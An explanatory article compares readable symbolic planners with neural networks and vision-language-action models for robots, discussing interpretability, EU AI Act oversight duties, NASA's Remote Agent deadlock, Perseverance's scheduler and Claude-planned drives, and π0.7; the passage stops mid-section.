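# Readable planning models and neural networks for robots: how each performs and how well people can oversee it

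## How robots choose their actions and what a human overseer has to do

An autonomous robot's software uses readings from cameras and other sensors to decide what the robot will do next. Engineers have two main ways of building the part that makes this decision. They can write a model of the robot's surroundings in terms people can read ("the cup is on the table", "the gripper can pick something up only when it is empty") and have a program work out a series of actions from it. Or they can train a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, on recordings of the job until it produces suitable movements without such a description. Many current robots combine the two.

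Most industrial robots hardly need to choose their actions. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) puts the number in use at around five million, most of which repeat a single job, such as spray-painting cars, that an engineer can specify in advance. In a home or a hospital, the right action depends on where things are. A policy is any rule or network that maps what the robot senses to its next action, and *Integrated Task and Motion Planning* (Garrett, Chitnis and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the field, describes writing a full policy by hand for such places as impractical. The robot has to work out its own actions, and a person has to monitor the result.

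### Choosing steps and computing movements

Task planning chooses which steps to take and in what order, and motion planning computes the movements that carry out each step. For a robot arm with *d* joints, a configuration *q* is a list of *d* numbers that fixes the arm's posture. A function *F*(*q*) equals 1 when the arm in that posture touches nothing it should not touch, and 0 otherwise. The motion planner looks for a continuous path from the current configuration to any desired configuration along which *F* stays at 1.

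Such a path gets the gripper to the cup without hitting the table, but it doesn't move the cup. To rearrange objects, the robot has to grasp and release them, and somebody or something must decide which ones and in what order.

A robot's choice of steps and its choice of movements affect each other. Garrett and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to put a pot on a burner. Its plan might have four steps: move to the pot, pick it up, move to the stove and put it down. If a kettle is already on the burner, no grasp, position or path will make those steps work, and the robot needs a new plan that starts with moving the kettle. Task and motion planning (TAMP) is the joint search for a sequence of steps and the collision-free movements to carry them out.

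### The cup and the closed cupboard

Suppose a robot with one gripper can reach a table and a closed cupboard. Its instruction is "put the cup in the cupboard".

A symbolic model describes this scene as a set of named facts, each true or false. The usual notation is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which Drew McDermott and colleagues devised in 1998 for a competition between planning programs. The robot starts with three true facts: `(on cup table)`, `(closed cupboard)` and `(hand-empty)`. The goal is one fact, `(in cup cupboard)`. What the robot can do takes the form of operators. Each has preconditions, which must hold before the robot can act, and effects, which list what the action changes:

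```
(:action open-door
  :parameters   (?c)
  :precondition (and (closed ?c) (hand-empty))
  :effect       (and (open ?c) (not (closed ?c))))

(:action pick-up
  :parameters   (?o ?s)
  :precondition (and (on ?o ?s) (hand-empty))
  :effect       (and (holding ?o) (not (on ?o ?s))
                     (not (hand-empty))))

(:action put-in
  :parameters   (?o ?c)
  :precondition (and (holding ?o) (open ?c))
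  :effect       (and (in ?o ?c) (hand-empty)
                     (not (holding ?o))))
```

The words with question marks are placeholders. The planner replaces them with actual objects, so `?o` becomes the cup, `?s` the table and `?c` the cupboard. The same three operators would therefore work for ten cups and four cupboards.

The planner now searches. In the starting state the robot could do either of two things, open the door or pick up the cup. Suppose it picks up the cup. The gripper is then full, so `open-door` no longer applies, and the door is still closed, so `put-in` does not apply either. That branch is dead. If the robot opens the door first, `pick-up` still applies, and after it `put-in`, which makes the goal true. The plan is:

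1. `open-door cupboard`
2. `pick-up cup table`
3. `put-in cup cupboard`

The robot opens the door first because opening a door requires an empty hand. This order follows from the actions' preconditions, so nobody had to specify it, and a reader can trace it back to the empty-hand requirement.

The robot can reach only five states here, so the planner could try everything. This quickly becomes impractical in larger problems, because the number of states generally grows exponentially with the number of variables. Garrett and colleagues describe a kitchen with one robot, one pizza, one book and four locations that already has 600 possible states. Practical planners therefore solve a simplified version of the problem at each point in the search and use the solution to estimate how far away the goal is. A common simplification is to ignore every "not" in the effects, so that facts, once true,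 stay true. Even the simplified problem has no solution once the robot is holding the cup with the door closed, because opening the door requires an empty hand and the only action that empties the hand requires an open door, so the planner can drop that branch without searching further.

PDDL describes actions but does not carry them out. In *Learning Symbolic Operators for Task and Motion Planning* (2021), each operator also comes with a controller, the program that carries out the action, and the operator's effects predict what will be true when the controller has finished. The three operators above leave out many conditions, such as a full shelf, a wet cup or a door that sticks. A person has to think of each of these and write it in, and this labour, with the gaps it leaves, is the main drawback of a readable model. *Macro-Operator Generation and Predicate Selection for TAMP Operator Learning*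 (2026) calls reliance on operators written by human experts nearly universal among closely integrated TAMP systems, and tries to learn the operators from data instead.

### The same task for a neural network

A neural policy gets the same instruction but no list of facts. *The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) describes the inputs and outputs of a vision-language-action model (VLA) that controls a simulated arm. A VLA is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction in words and outputs robot movements. This one receives two colour images of 256 by 256 pixels, one from a fixed camera and one from a camera on the wrist, which together amount to nearly 400,000 numbers. It also receives the instruction as text and eight numbers for the position and orientation of the gripper and the state of its fingers. It outputs seven numbers: three to shift the gripper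 along three axes, three to turn it about those axes, and one to open or close it.

For the cup, one such output might mean "a little forward, slightly down, no rotation, gripper open". The arm makes that small movement, new images come in, and the cycle repeats many times a second. Some networks output a short series of movements at once but otherwise work the same way. Putting away one cup takes many of these lists, and no item in any of them represents "the door is closed". If the robot goes to the door first, it is because the people or programs that supplied its training examples did.

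The training objective makes this plain. In the basic form of imitation learning that Duggan and colleagues describe, the network π sees the recorded situation *s* at each of *T* moments and proposes an action, and training reduces the average squared distance between that proposal and the action *a* that the demonstrator took:

L(π) = (1/T) Σ ‖π(sₜ) − aₜ‖²

The formula rewards acting like the demonstrator at each moment. It has no term for whether the cup ended up in the cupboard, and none for a rule such as "never pull at the door with a full gripper". A network can, and often does, learn such regularities from examples, but a person can only find out whether it has by watching it work or examining it by other means. The advantage is that nobody had to name the facts, since glass cups, odd handles and half-open doors are simply more images to learn from.

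Duggan and colleagues also test a neuro-symbolic system, which combines the two approaches. A symbolic planner chooses the steps, a separate network carries out each one, and another network estimates from images where the objects are. For the cup, such a robot would produce the same three-line plan as before, but it would use networks to detect that the door is closed and to perform `pick-up`. The plan is readable, but the networks that supply its inputs and carry out its steps work with numbers. The system depends on grounding, the link between a symbol such as `(on cup table)` and the sensor data.

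### Behaviour trees and scene graphs

Planners are not the only readable format. Behaviour trees come from the computer game industry, where developers used them to control characters, and Colledanchise and Ögren (2017), in *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI*, set out how robots use them. A behaviour tree is a tree of conditions and actions that the software checks repeatedly from the root. At a fixed rate the root sends a signal, called a tick, down the branches, and each node that receives it answers Success, Failure or Running. A Sequence node ticks its children in order and stops at the first that has not succeeded. A Fallback node ticks its children in order and stops at the first that has not failed. The cup task might look like this:

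```
Fallback
  Condition: cup in cupboard?
  Sequence
    Fallback
      Condition: door open?
      Action: open the door
    Fallback
      Condition: cup in hand?
      Action: pick up the cup
    Action: put the cup in the cupboard
```

The inner pairs follow a common pattern of checking whether a condition is true and, if it isn't, acting to make it true. *Flexible Behavior Trees* (2022) illustrates this with the condition "Not Hungry", followed by things to eat. If the refrigerator is empty, the next option is the apple.

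Because each tick rechecks the tree's conditions, the robot can handle some surprises without replanning. In Colledanchise and Ögren's example, a robot is carrying a ball to a bin when someone takes the ball and puts it on the floor. At the next tick the condition "ball close" fails, and the robot abandons the bin and goes back for the ball. With the cup tree, the robot would likewise pick up a dropped cup if it was still within reach. But if the door swung shut while the robot was holding the cup, "Door open?" would fail, "open the door" would fail because the gripper was full, and the whole tree would return Failure. A careful reader can find that gap in the tree and add a branch that makes the robot set the cup down first.

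The tree doesn't record what each action changes. It stores the order of the steps but not the reason for that order, so it cannot reorder them for a new task as a planner can. A designer or another program must supply the order. Colledanchise and Ögren describe ways to generate trees by planning and by learning.

A scene graph stores the state of the robot's surroundings as nodes and links. For example, the table, cup, cupboard and gripper each have a node, a link "on" runs from the cup to the table, and the cupboard has the label "closed". When the robot picks up the cup, the cup's link moves from the table to the gripper. Garrett and colleagues use a similar structure, the kinematic graph, in which links represent physical attachment. If the robot lifts a plate with a pizza on it, one link changes, and the pizza moves with the plate because the two are still attached. A scene graph contains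 no actions, so a planner or network still has to use it to choose what the robot does.

### What "interpretable" can mean

People often call the symbolic formats interpretable and neural networks black boxes. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) distinguishes several meanings of "interpretable". The strictest is simulatability, which means a person can work through every calculation from the inputs to the output in a reasonable time. Decomposability is a weaker demand. It requires each part to have a meaning a person can grasp, even if nobody can hold all the parts in mind together. Algorithmic transparency is an understanding of how the learning procedure behaves, which matters less to someone watching a robot. Explanation after the fact is a separate category, in which the model stays opaque and a sentence or a highlighted image, for example, accounts for its output.

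The three cup operators meet the strictest demand, since anyone can work through all five states with a pencil. A planner with three hundred operators does not, because no one can run the search in their head or be sure which plan will come out, even though each operator still makes sense by itself and a person can follow a finished plan line by line. Lipton argues that rule-based systems and decision trees are not inherently interpretable, and that an unwieldy rule list may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Researchers who want simulatable models have to keep them small. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compares models generally considered interpretable, and its decision trees qualify only because the experimenters cap their depth.

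Explanations produced after the fact are attractive because they require no changes to the model and don't reduce its performance. But they can be misleading, as Lipton illustrates with a game-playing program. One model chose the moves, and a second model, trained on human players' explanations, described the strategy in words. Those descriptions could sound sensible and still have nothing to do with how the first model chose its moves.

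In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which reflect the process that produced the decision. They write about language software, but the distinction also applies to robots. They describe a judge who sees a program's estimate that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but unfaithful reason for it, and suggest that this may be the worst possible outcome. Explanations can also help people work better without being faithful. In one of their thought experiments, software highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon do better because they can spot the wrong answers by the odd highlighting, yet the highlighting never shows what the software relied on. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a model's reputation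 for being readable by design also has to be tested. They expect faithfulness to come in degrees.

A robot's account can be faithful and still be wrong about the world, so we also need to distinguish faithfulness from accuracy. For example, three robots could each display the cup plan on a screen.

- A single neural network moves the first robot's arm, and separate software writes the plan for the benefit of onlookers. The plan is readable and may even match what happens, but it is not faithful.
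- The second robot really does follow the plan, but its camera has mistaken an open glass door for a closed one. The plan is readable and faithful, and it rests on a false fact. The robot reaches for a handle that is not where it expects it.
- The third robot has its starting facts right, but the cup slips out of the gripper on the way. Unless a sensor reports the loss, the model goes on listing `(holding cup)` as true, and the robot solemnly puts nothing in the cupboard.

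A learned rule can match the data and still be a dangerous guide to action. Lipton describes a medical model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. The pattern was real because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively, but it was a dangerous basis for deciding who needed urgent care. Someone who can read such a rule may catch the problem, but only if they know how hospitals treat these patients, which is not in the model.

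### Four tasks for the overseer

Readability is worth having if it helps people do something, and the European Union's AI Act suggests what that might be. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively while the systems are in use. Paragraph 4, which the European Commission's *Article 14* page reproduces in its current version, sets out what overseers must be able to do. Four tasks follow from that paragraph.

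| Oversight task | Basis in Article 14(4) | With the cup robot |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting what the robot will do | (a) understand its capacities and limitations | Will it open the door before it picks up the cup? |
| Noticing an error | (a) monitor its operation and detect anomalies | The gripper has closed on air and the arm carries on |
| Finding the cause | (a) address anomalies; (c) interpret the output correctly | Did the camera misplace the cup, or does an operator lack a condition? |
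| Correcting it | (d) override or reverse the output; (e) intervene or stop it safely | Halt the arm, then change what made it go wrong |

The Act does not divide the work this way, and the fit is loosest for finding causes. Point (c) covers interpreting outputs, which is less than diagnosis. But a person who cannot tell a bad camera reading from a missing precondition can hardly "address" the anomaly in a lasting way. The Act also requires little in the way of correction. A stop button, or a similar procedure that brings the machine to a safe halt, covers the urgent part, and a robot of any design can have one. Preventing the same error from recurring is harder and depends much more on the kind of model.

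Under point (b) of the same paragraph, overseers have to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. This bias affects all four tasks. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that the Act focuses on the companies that provide AI systems and does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. This matters for readable plans because a neat list of steps on a screen may make overseers less vigilant.

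A robot's mistakes are hard to notice because it makes so many movements. Rachman and colleagues say that people must be able to predict a robot's behaviour before they can use it. They calculate that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day makes 100 mistakes a day. Over a full 24 hours, that is a movement about every nine seconds. No one can inspect them all carefully, so an overseer needs either a robot that rarely surprises them or a signal that indicates which movements to check.

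None of this binds robot makers yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties, including Article 14. They start on 2 December 2027 for systems that count as high-risk because of a use listed in Annex III of the Act, and on 2 August 2028 for those that count as high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, under the laws in Annex I.

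The same amendment also changed the rules for machinery, the category that matters most for industrial robots. Article 14 will not apply directly to AI that is high-risk because it is a safety component of a machine or is itself the machine. Instead, the European Commission has to write matching requirements into the EU's Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a briefing from a French body that works on occupational risks, gives 20 January 2027 as the date the Machinery Regulation itself takes effect, and notes that the strength of the AI requirements will depend on what the Commission writes. The four tasks are a fair summary of what European law means by oversight, but the binding wording for many robots does not exist yet.

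### Two expectations

Researchers disagree about whether readable models help with these tasks and how much they reduce performance. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that people should use models that are interpretable from the start for serious decisions, because attempts to explain opaque ones tend to prolong bad practice. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) finds no scientific evidence of a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability across the whole process of working with data, in which people who understand a model can also improve it. It concedes that extremely small models usually lose some accuracy. These arguments give reason to hope that a readable model makes it possible to oversee a robot, because people can foresee the next step, spot the wrong fact and change the faulty line, and that the robot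 need not be any worse at its job.

Many practitioners doubt that readable models are worth the ability they give up. *The Price of Interpretability* (2019) reports that practitioners are reluctant to lose the accuracy of black-box models and would rather construct explanations afterwards. Lipton warns that some arguments against black boxes would rule out any system able to match people at complex tasks. Most of this dispute concerns programs that make predictions, such as those used for bail or medical treatment, but robots that handle objects give more grounds for doubt. Experts still write most operators by hand, kitchens are full of things that nobody thought to put in the model, and a robot whose every step can be inspected may still fail to put the cup away.

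## Symbolic planners on spacecraft: Remote Agent and Perseverance

In the late 1960s the Stanford Research Institute built Shakey, a wheeled robot whose planner, STRIPS, chose actions from operators with preconditions and effects, much as PDDL planners do now. Fikes and Nilsson (1993) later called the robot, its surroundings and its tasks quite simple by 1990s standards. A second program, PLANEX, carried out the plans. *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) describes how it ran only the steps the task still required and repeated any that had failed. Each plan was stored with a table of the facts that had to hold at each step for the rest of the plan to work. PLANEX compared these facts with its current model of the room and went to the latest step whose facts all held. In the cup example, it would skip `open-door` if the cupboard was already open, and go back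 to `pick-up` if the cup was on the table again. Because PLANEX checked the plan against this model, it could not catch an error in the model itself. *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (1972) describes how to replace the particular objects in a stored plan with placeholders, so that one plan could serve a family of tasks.

### Remote Agent's three programs

In May 1999 NASA put a much larger planner, Remote Agent, in charge of Deep Space 1, a probe for testing new technology. Remote Agent controlled the probe for 29 hours from 17 May and for six more on 21 May, according to *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives*, from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL). Ground controllers normally send a spacecraft detailed sequences of timed commands, but they gave Remote Agent goals instead. Its mission profile contained only two, according to *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard,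 Dorais and colleagues, 2000): take navigation readings for an hour every day, and run the ion engine for at most 12 hours.

The planner represented each part of the spacecraft as a timeline divided into intervals. An interval might be "thrusting" or "standby" on the engine's timeline, and "aimed at a fixed target" or "turning" on the pointing timeline. Constraints linked the intervals. For example, thrusting needed a standby interval directly before and after it, had to take place while pointing was constant, and drew 2,416 watts. Starting from the goals and the spacecraft's current state, the planner added the intervals that the constraints required and undid earlier choices when it could not continue. Unlike the cup operators, which have no durations, these constraints let the planner arrange activities that overlapped and shared power. Each plan took 50 to 90 minutes to compute.

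The executive broke each planned task into commands and sent them to the spacecraft's other software. It also monitored the conditions a task relied on. If a task needed a switch on and the switch went off, the executive tried to turn it back on.

Livingstone, the diagnosis program, used a model in which engineers had listed the normal and failed states of each type of spacecraft component and the sensor readings expected in each state. Suppose the executive commands a switch to turn off, but the current sensor still reads 0.3 amps. Livingstone searches for the most likely combination of component states that fits both the commands and the readings, infers that the switch is still on, and recommends repeating the command. If no repair works, the executive drops the plan, puts the spacecraft on standby and requests a new plan. Livingstone could therefore help an overseer find the causes of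 hardware faults, but its models did not cover Remote Agent's own code.

### The deadlock in flight

The experiment began at 11:04 on Monday morning, Pacific time. The first plan worried the ground team because a graph of the planner's search showed much more backtracking than in a ground test the day before. The extra backtracking occurred because a file of target asteroids differed between the spacecraft and the test computer. The planner was solving a slightly different problem, and it produced a correct plan. Bernard and colleagues admit that their discomfort mirrored the objections of autonomy's critics.

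The next hours went well. The team simulated a camera switch stuck in the "on" position, and the planner produced a new plan that left the camera on. The spacecraft photographed asteroids and started its ion engine. But at about seven on Tuesday morning, the team saw that Remote Agent had not turned the engine off as expected.

Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, reproduce the code responsible. Two tasks in the executive ran at the same time and woke each other with signals. A counter went up with every signal, so that a task could tell whether one had arrived while it was busy. One of the tasks repeated this loop:

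1. Compare the counter with the value recorded last time.
2. If it has not changed, sleep until the next signal.
3. Record the counter's new value and send a signal to the other task.

In flight, a signal arrived after the comparison in step 1 but before the task went to sleep in step 2. The comparison had found the counter unchanged, so the task went to sleep, waiting for a signal that had already arrived. The other task couldn't send another until it received one from the first, so each waited indefinitely for the other, a situation called a deadlock. The code lacked a critical section, a stretch of program that other tasks cannot interrupt, around the comparison and the decision to sleep.

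The ground team narrowed the problem down with telemetry, the data that the spacecraft sent back. Remote Agent reported each significant event and the messages between its parts. The engineers could see that plan execution had stopped, although the software was still running and had not abandoned the plan. They could also rule out a failure to send just one command. The executive still accepted simple commands from the ground, so the team used these to collect more information and then ended the run. By late Tuesday afternoon they had found the missing critical section.

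One of their displays, ExecView, was less helpful. It showed the plan as easy-to-read coloured bars along timelines, but it could not handle missing data packets and gave some incorrect information about how far the plan had got.

The team wrote a correction, but the Deep Space 1 project decided against sending it because it hadn't been tested enough. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) reports that the team instead spent about ten hours overnight designing and testing a six-hour scenario for the remaining 30% of the experiment's objectives. They judged a second deadlock very unlikely in so short a run and prepared a procedure in case one occurred.

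Friday's run had a different fault. A message about the state of the ion engine got lost on its way to Remote Agent, so Remote Agent's record of the engine was out of date. This is a grounding error, since the rules were sound but a fact they relied on was wrong. The error did no harm, and the experiment met all its objectives.

### Whether the model or the code was at fault

The deadlock came from the executive's code, so an engineer could have read every planning constraint and component model without finding it. The loop itself was also readable and only a few lines long, but the error depended on exactly when a signal arrived. According to JPL, the team had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth without seeing the error.

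A more reliable way to find such errors is model checking, in which a program works through every possible order of events in a simplified version of the software. In 1997, Havelund and colleagues model-checked another part of the executive and found five errors, one with exactly the same pattern as the later deadlock. Building the simplified version took about 12 person-weeks. The code that failed in flight had not been written yet, and the group had neither the task nor the resources to check the whole executive.

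After the failure, the same group spent a weekend trying to find the error without help from the flight team. Some members picked out about 700 lines of suspicious code, and others built a small model of it and ran the checker, which reported the deadlock. The test was only partly blind, because the group knew that the failure involved communication between two processes and recognised the pattern from 1997. It still shows that the methods available at the time could find the error.

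Bernard and colleagues conclude that the programs that use the models need to be checked as thoroughly as the models themselves. The models also caused many problems before the flight. Of the team's 580 problem reports, 233 concerned the planner. About 45% of those were about its model, and fewer than 10% were about the program that searched for plans.

Some of the worst problems came from combinations of constraints. In one case, the planner's success depended on the combination of the time the engine took to start, the time until the next chance to photograph asteroids, and the length of a turn. The automatic tests covered every pair of values but not every combination of three. In many of these late cases, the planner worked as designed but couldn't find a plan in the time allowed. Nobody could see this by reading the constraints one by one, which illustrates Lipton's distinction between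 decomposability and simulatability.

Correcting the software also took more than editing a line, because even a small change to a model could have unexpected effects elsewhere, and the team had to repeat laborious tests to rule them out. From January 1999, a board reviewed every proposed change to Remote Agent's software. It rejected 18 of 66, including six of the last ten, and often preferred to keep a known bug and avoid the situations that would trigger it. A readable model makes it easier to find the line to change, but checking that the change is safe still takes a lot of work.

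### Perseverance's onboard scheduler

Remote Agent was an experiment of a few days. The Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in February 2021, has used an onboard planner in its regular work since 5 October 2023. According to *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024), the planner replaced a master sequence, sent by operators, that fixed when the rover woke, worked, warmed its instruments and slept. To be safe, operators allowed generous amounts of time and energy, and much of both went unused. On the earlier rover Curiosity, activities took on average 28% less time than predicted.

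Operators now send a list of activities, each with a priority, a range of permitted start times and its requirements. An activity may need the robot arm, a certain amount of energy, or another activity to have finished first. The planner takes the activities in order of priority, schedules each at a time that satisfies the constraints, and never moves it afterwards. This can produce a worse schedule than a fuller search would, but it takes less computation, and the rover's processor is slow and shared with other programs.

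While the rover works, a companion program moves an activity earlier if the previous one finishes early, or later if it runs long. A larger deviation, such as a failed activity, triggers a new round of scheduling. Operators can also limit how far one failure spreads, for example by specifying that an activity may start once another has finished or if the planner has left that other activity out of the plan.

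Parjan and Gaines report that the planner saved energy in its first weeks. In one case the rover drove 70 metres further than predicted on the way to a parking place, which freed a Martian day for other work. JPL had tested the planner beforehand against 154 requirements and resolved 57 anomalies, including several critical ones in how it managed heating. JPL (2025) dates the start of development to 2016, so the planner took about seven years to reach regular use.

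### Explaining why an activity is missing

The people who plan the rover's day most often ask why an activity they requested is not in the schedule. This is harder for them to work out than why the scheduler put an activity in an impossible place, which they can usually trace to a constraint they forgot. *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien, 2020) presents Crosscheck, a tool that finds why an activity was left out. It works with a scheduler on Earth that uses the same core algorithm as the one on the rover.

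Crosscheck first looks for the point in scheduling where the activity stopped fitting. Suppose the activity is fortieth in priority order. Crosscheck runs the scheduler again with only the first 20 activities and the missing one. If the missing activity now fits, the obstacle is further down the list; otherwise, it is among the first 20. Crosscheck halves the range each time, so it needs about six runs to find the step. This works because the scheduler never revises an earlier choice.

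The tool then looks for conflicting constraints. For each constraint, it computes the periods in which the activity could happen. For example, the permitted start times might allow only the morning, while another activity occupies the arm until the afternoon. Each constraint can be satisfied alone, but no time satisfies both. Crosscheck tests single constraints, then pairs, then groups of three, and stops at the smallest group with no period in common. In principle, the number of combinations grows exponentially, but in realistic plans Agrawal and colleagues never found a minimal conflict with more than three constraints.

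Some explanations point directly to a correction. In one example, an activity requires the drill to be stowed, but no earlier activity stows it, so the planner has to add one that does or change the rover's starting state. If the battery would run too low, Crosscheck lists earlier activities by the energy they use. In one list, warming up the driving system takes about 232 watt-hours and warming up the arm about 162, which shows where a change would help most.

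These explanations are largely faithful in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, because Crosscheck gets them by running the scheduler and examining its actual constraints. The energy list is less exact. If the battery fills up partway through the day, earlier activities can't have caused a later shortage, but the version Agrawal and colleagues describe still lists them.

In weekly trials, the mission's science planners could usually tell from Crosscheck's notes what they needed to change. They also needed training, because terms such as "valid interval" were unfamiliar and some information made sense only to people who knew that the scheduler works in order of priority. This evidence is the developers' own account of user feedback, and they did not measure whether the tool made people faster or more accurate.

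### The drives that Claude planned

On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance followed two routes that an AI model had planned. Rover routes consist of waypoints, fixed locations where the rover takes up a new set of instructions. Human drivers had always chosen these waypoints until JPL used Claude, an Anthropic model that works with both text and images. According to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), Claude used high-resolution images from orbit and data on the slope of the ground to identify bedrock, boulder fields, sand ripples and other features, then laid out a continuous path with waypoints.

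Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that JPL's engineers gave Claude data and experience from years of driving rovers. Claude put the route together from ten-metre segments, reviewed the result and revised the waypoints. It wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, which JPL had developed for earlier Mars rovers and which is based on XML, a common way of labelling data in text files. Although a neural network had chosen the route, rover drivers could read the resulting file and a simulator could run it.

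JPL then ran the commands through its "digital twin", a virtual copy of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables before sending them to Mars. It used the simulation to project the rover's positions and check for hazards along the way.

People reviewed the route as well and, according to Anthropic, made only minor changes. The drivers divided one part of the route more finely, where it passed through a narrow corridor with sand ripples on both sides. They had images from the rover's own cameras that showed the ripples more clearly, which Claude had not seen. The rover then drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 on the second.

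The file gave the waypoints but not the reasons for them, and Claude's comments on its own route may not have been a faithful account of those reasons. The drivers could manage without one because they could judge the route by comparing it with the terrain. They could also easily guess the cause of the weak spot in the corridor, since Claude had lacked the relevant images. If Claude had misjudged a slope that was plain in its data, the drivers could still have moved the waypoint, but they would have had no equivalent of Crosscheck for finding out why Claude made the mistake.

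The waypoints also left some choices to the rover, whose AutoNav system steers around obstacles between them. Two drives are not much evidence, and neither JPL nor Anthropic compares Claude's routes with ones that human planners drew for the same ground. The claim that the method will halve planning time is a forecast by the engineers, reported by Anthropic, which makes Claude.

### Time to review a plan

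A signal took about 20 minutes to reach Mars at the time of these drives. Nobody can steer a rover by hand with such a delay, so the team prepares and checks a drive before sending it, then studies the results. The longer of Claude's routes has about 25 ten-metre segments, few enough for a person to look at each one, whereas the robot in Rachman and colleagues' calculation makes 10,000 movements a day.

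The delay also keeps operators from stopping a rover in time, a safeguard that most robots on Earth have. If a rover heads for soft sand, the pictures showing the problem take 20 minutes to reach Earth, and a stop command takes another 20 minutes to reach the rover. The Spirit rover drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never got out. The careful review beforehand partly makes up for operators' inability to step in.

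Deep Space 1 had the different advantage of being able to wait for engineers to respond. When Remote Agent stopped carrying out its plan, the engine kept running and the spacecraft was in no apparent danger. The engineers had time to collect data before they ended the run, and they could disable Remote Agent with a single command. A car in traffic or a robot arm holding a pan of hot oil would need a safe response within a second or so, before anyone could read the telemetry.

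People approve only part of what the Perseverance rover does on Mars. More than 90% of its journey has relied on autonomous driving, a JPL researcher told Energy Daily, and its onboard planner can change the day's schedule without human approval. Engineers control these decisions mainly by setting limits in advance, such as areas the rover must stay inside or keep out of, permitted start times and a minimum battery charge.

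Robots on Earth can use limits of this kind too, even without a signal delay. A household robot could also display its three-step cup plan before it starts, and its owner could check the plan in a few seconds. But approving every small movement within `pick-up` would make the robot too slow to be useful, and a simulator would need an accurate copy of a kitchen that changes whenever someone uses it.

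## Vision-language-action models and how people correct them

The engineers who modelled Deep Space 1 could list the states of its switches because people had designed every part of the spacecraft. Nobody can list the states of a basket of laundry, because a crumpled T-shirt can take countless shapes. A fact like `(on shirt table)` leaves out where the sleeves are. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) point out in *π0.7* that the look of a cleanly folded T-shirt can be hard to describe even in ordinary language. Their model, also called π0.7, is a VLA from Physical Intelligence, a company that trains general-purpose models for robots. It folds T-shirts without a written description of the folded shirt, using camera images and what it has learned from recordings.

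### From images to movements

π0.7 has about five billion adjustable values, most of them in a vision-language model, a network that takes images and text as input. Physical Intelligence started from Gemma 3, a four-billion-value model that Google had already trained on images and text, so the robot recordings did not have to teach it what a fridge looks like. A smaller network of 860 million values, the action expert, takes the larger network's internal numbers as input and outputs movements. Its small size lets it run quickly.

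VLAs typically learn from demonstrations in which a person steers the robot by remote control. Each recording pairs the camera images and joint positions with the person's commands. During training, the network learns to predict an action chunk, a short series of movements. Its goal is to maximise the average of

log π(a | o, C)

where *a* is the recorded chunk, *o* the recent images and joint positions, and *C* the instruction and any other hints. In other words, training raises the probability that the network gives to what the demonstrator did next.

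Chunks keep the movements smooth, but they delay the robot's reactions. In *CLIFT* (2026), a VLA controls a humanoid robot in chunks of 1.6 seconds and computes the next chunk only when the current one ends. If someone moves the cup just after a chunk starts, the arm keeps moving towards the old position for over a second. A separate network keeps the robot balanced in the meantime.

The squared-distance formula for imitation learning has a weakness that most new VLAs avoid. Suppose half the demonstrators moved the gripper around the left side of a kettle and half around the right. The path with the smallest average squared distance from all of them goes straight into the kettle. Flow matching solves this by starting from random numbers. In training, the program takes a recorded chunk *A* and random noise *ε* and mixes them in a random proportion *τ* between 0 and 1, which gives *x* = *τA*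 + (1 − *τ*)*ε*. The network *v* learns to predict the direction from the noise to the recorded movement by minimising

‖v(x, τ, o, C) − (A − ε)‖²

When the robot acts, the program draws fresh noise and shifts it in the predicted direction in several small steps, until the noise has become a chunk of movements. Some noise becomes a path to the left of the kettle and some becomes a path to the right, but little becomes a path through the middle. Diffusion, an older and closely related method, removes the noise bit by bit. With either method, a robot may move differently on two runs with the same scene and instruction, which makes it harder to predict.

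### A planner that writes in words

An instruction such as "clean the kitchen" covers too many movements for one chunk, so π0.7 has a slower planning network that writes the next subtask, such as "open the fridge door". That phrase doesn't specify how to grasp the handle, so an image generator also draws what the cameras should see when the subtask is done. The VLA receives both the text and the pictures. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's robots divide the work similarly, with one model that interprets video and calls other programs as tools, and a separate VLA that moves the robot.

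A person can read these subtasks much like the steps of a symbolic plan, but they have no preconditions or effects, so the reader cannot check that one step makes the next one possible. They also constrain the robot less than symbolic steps do. During training, Ai and colleagues randomly leave out each part of the prompt so that the VLA learns to work with any combination of parts. The subtask text influences the robot's movements, but the VLA can also act without it, so someone who reads "open the fridge door" knows what instruction the VLA received but cannot be sure the robot will follow it.

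### Shirts, air fryers and rubbish bags

*HuGe* (2026) reports that recent VLAs and related models have folded clothes and towels, inserted connectors, assembled small parts, set tables and prepared coffee. Earlier automation failed at many of these jobs because no two cases were quite alike. Physical Intelligence quotes a customer that packs online orders, a job in which the items, soft packaging and workflow all vary. The customer says a VLA improves with more data rather than more hours of engineering.

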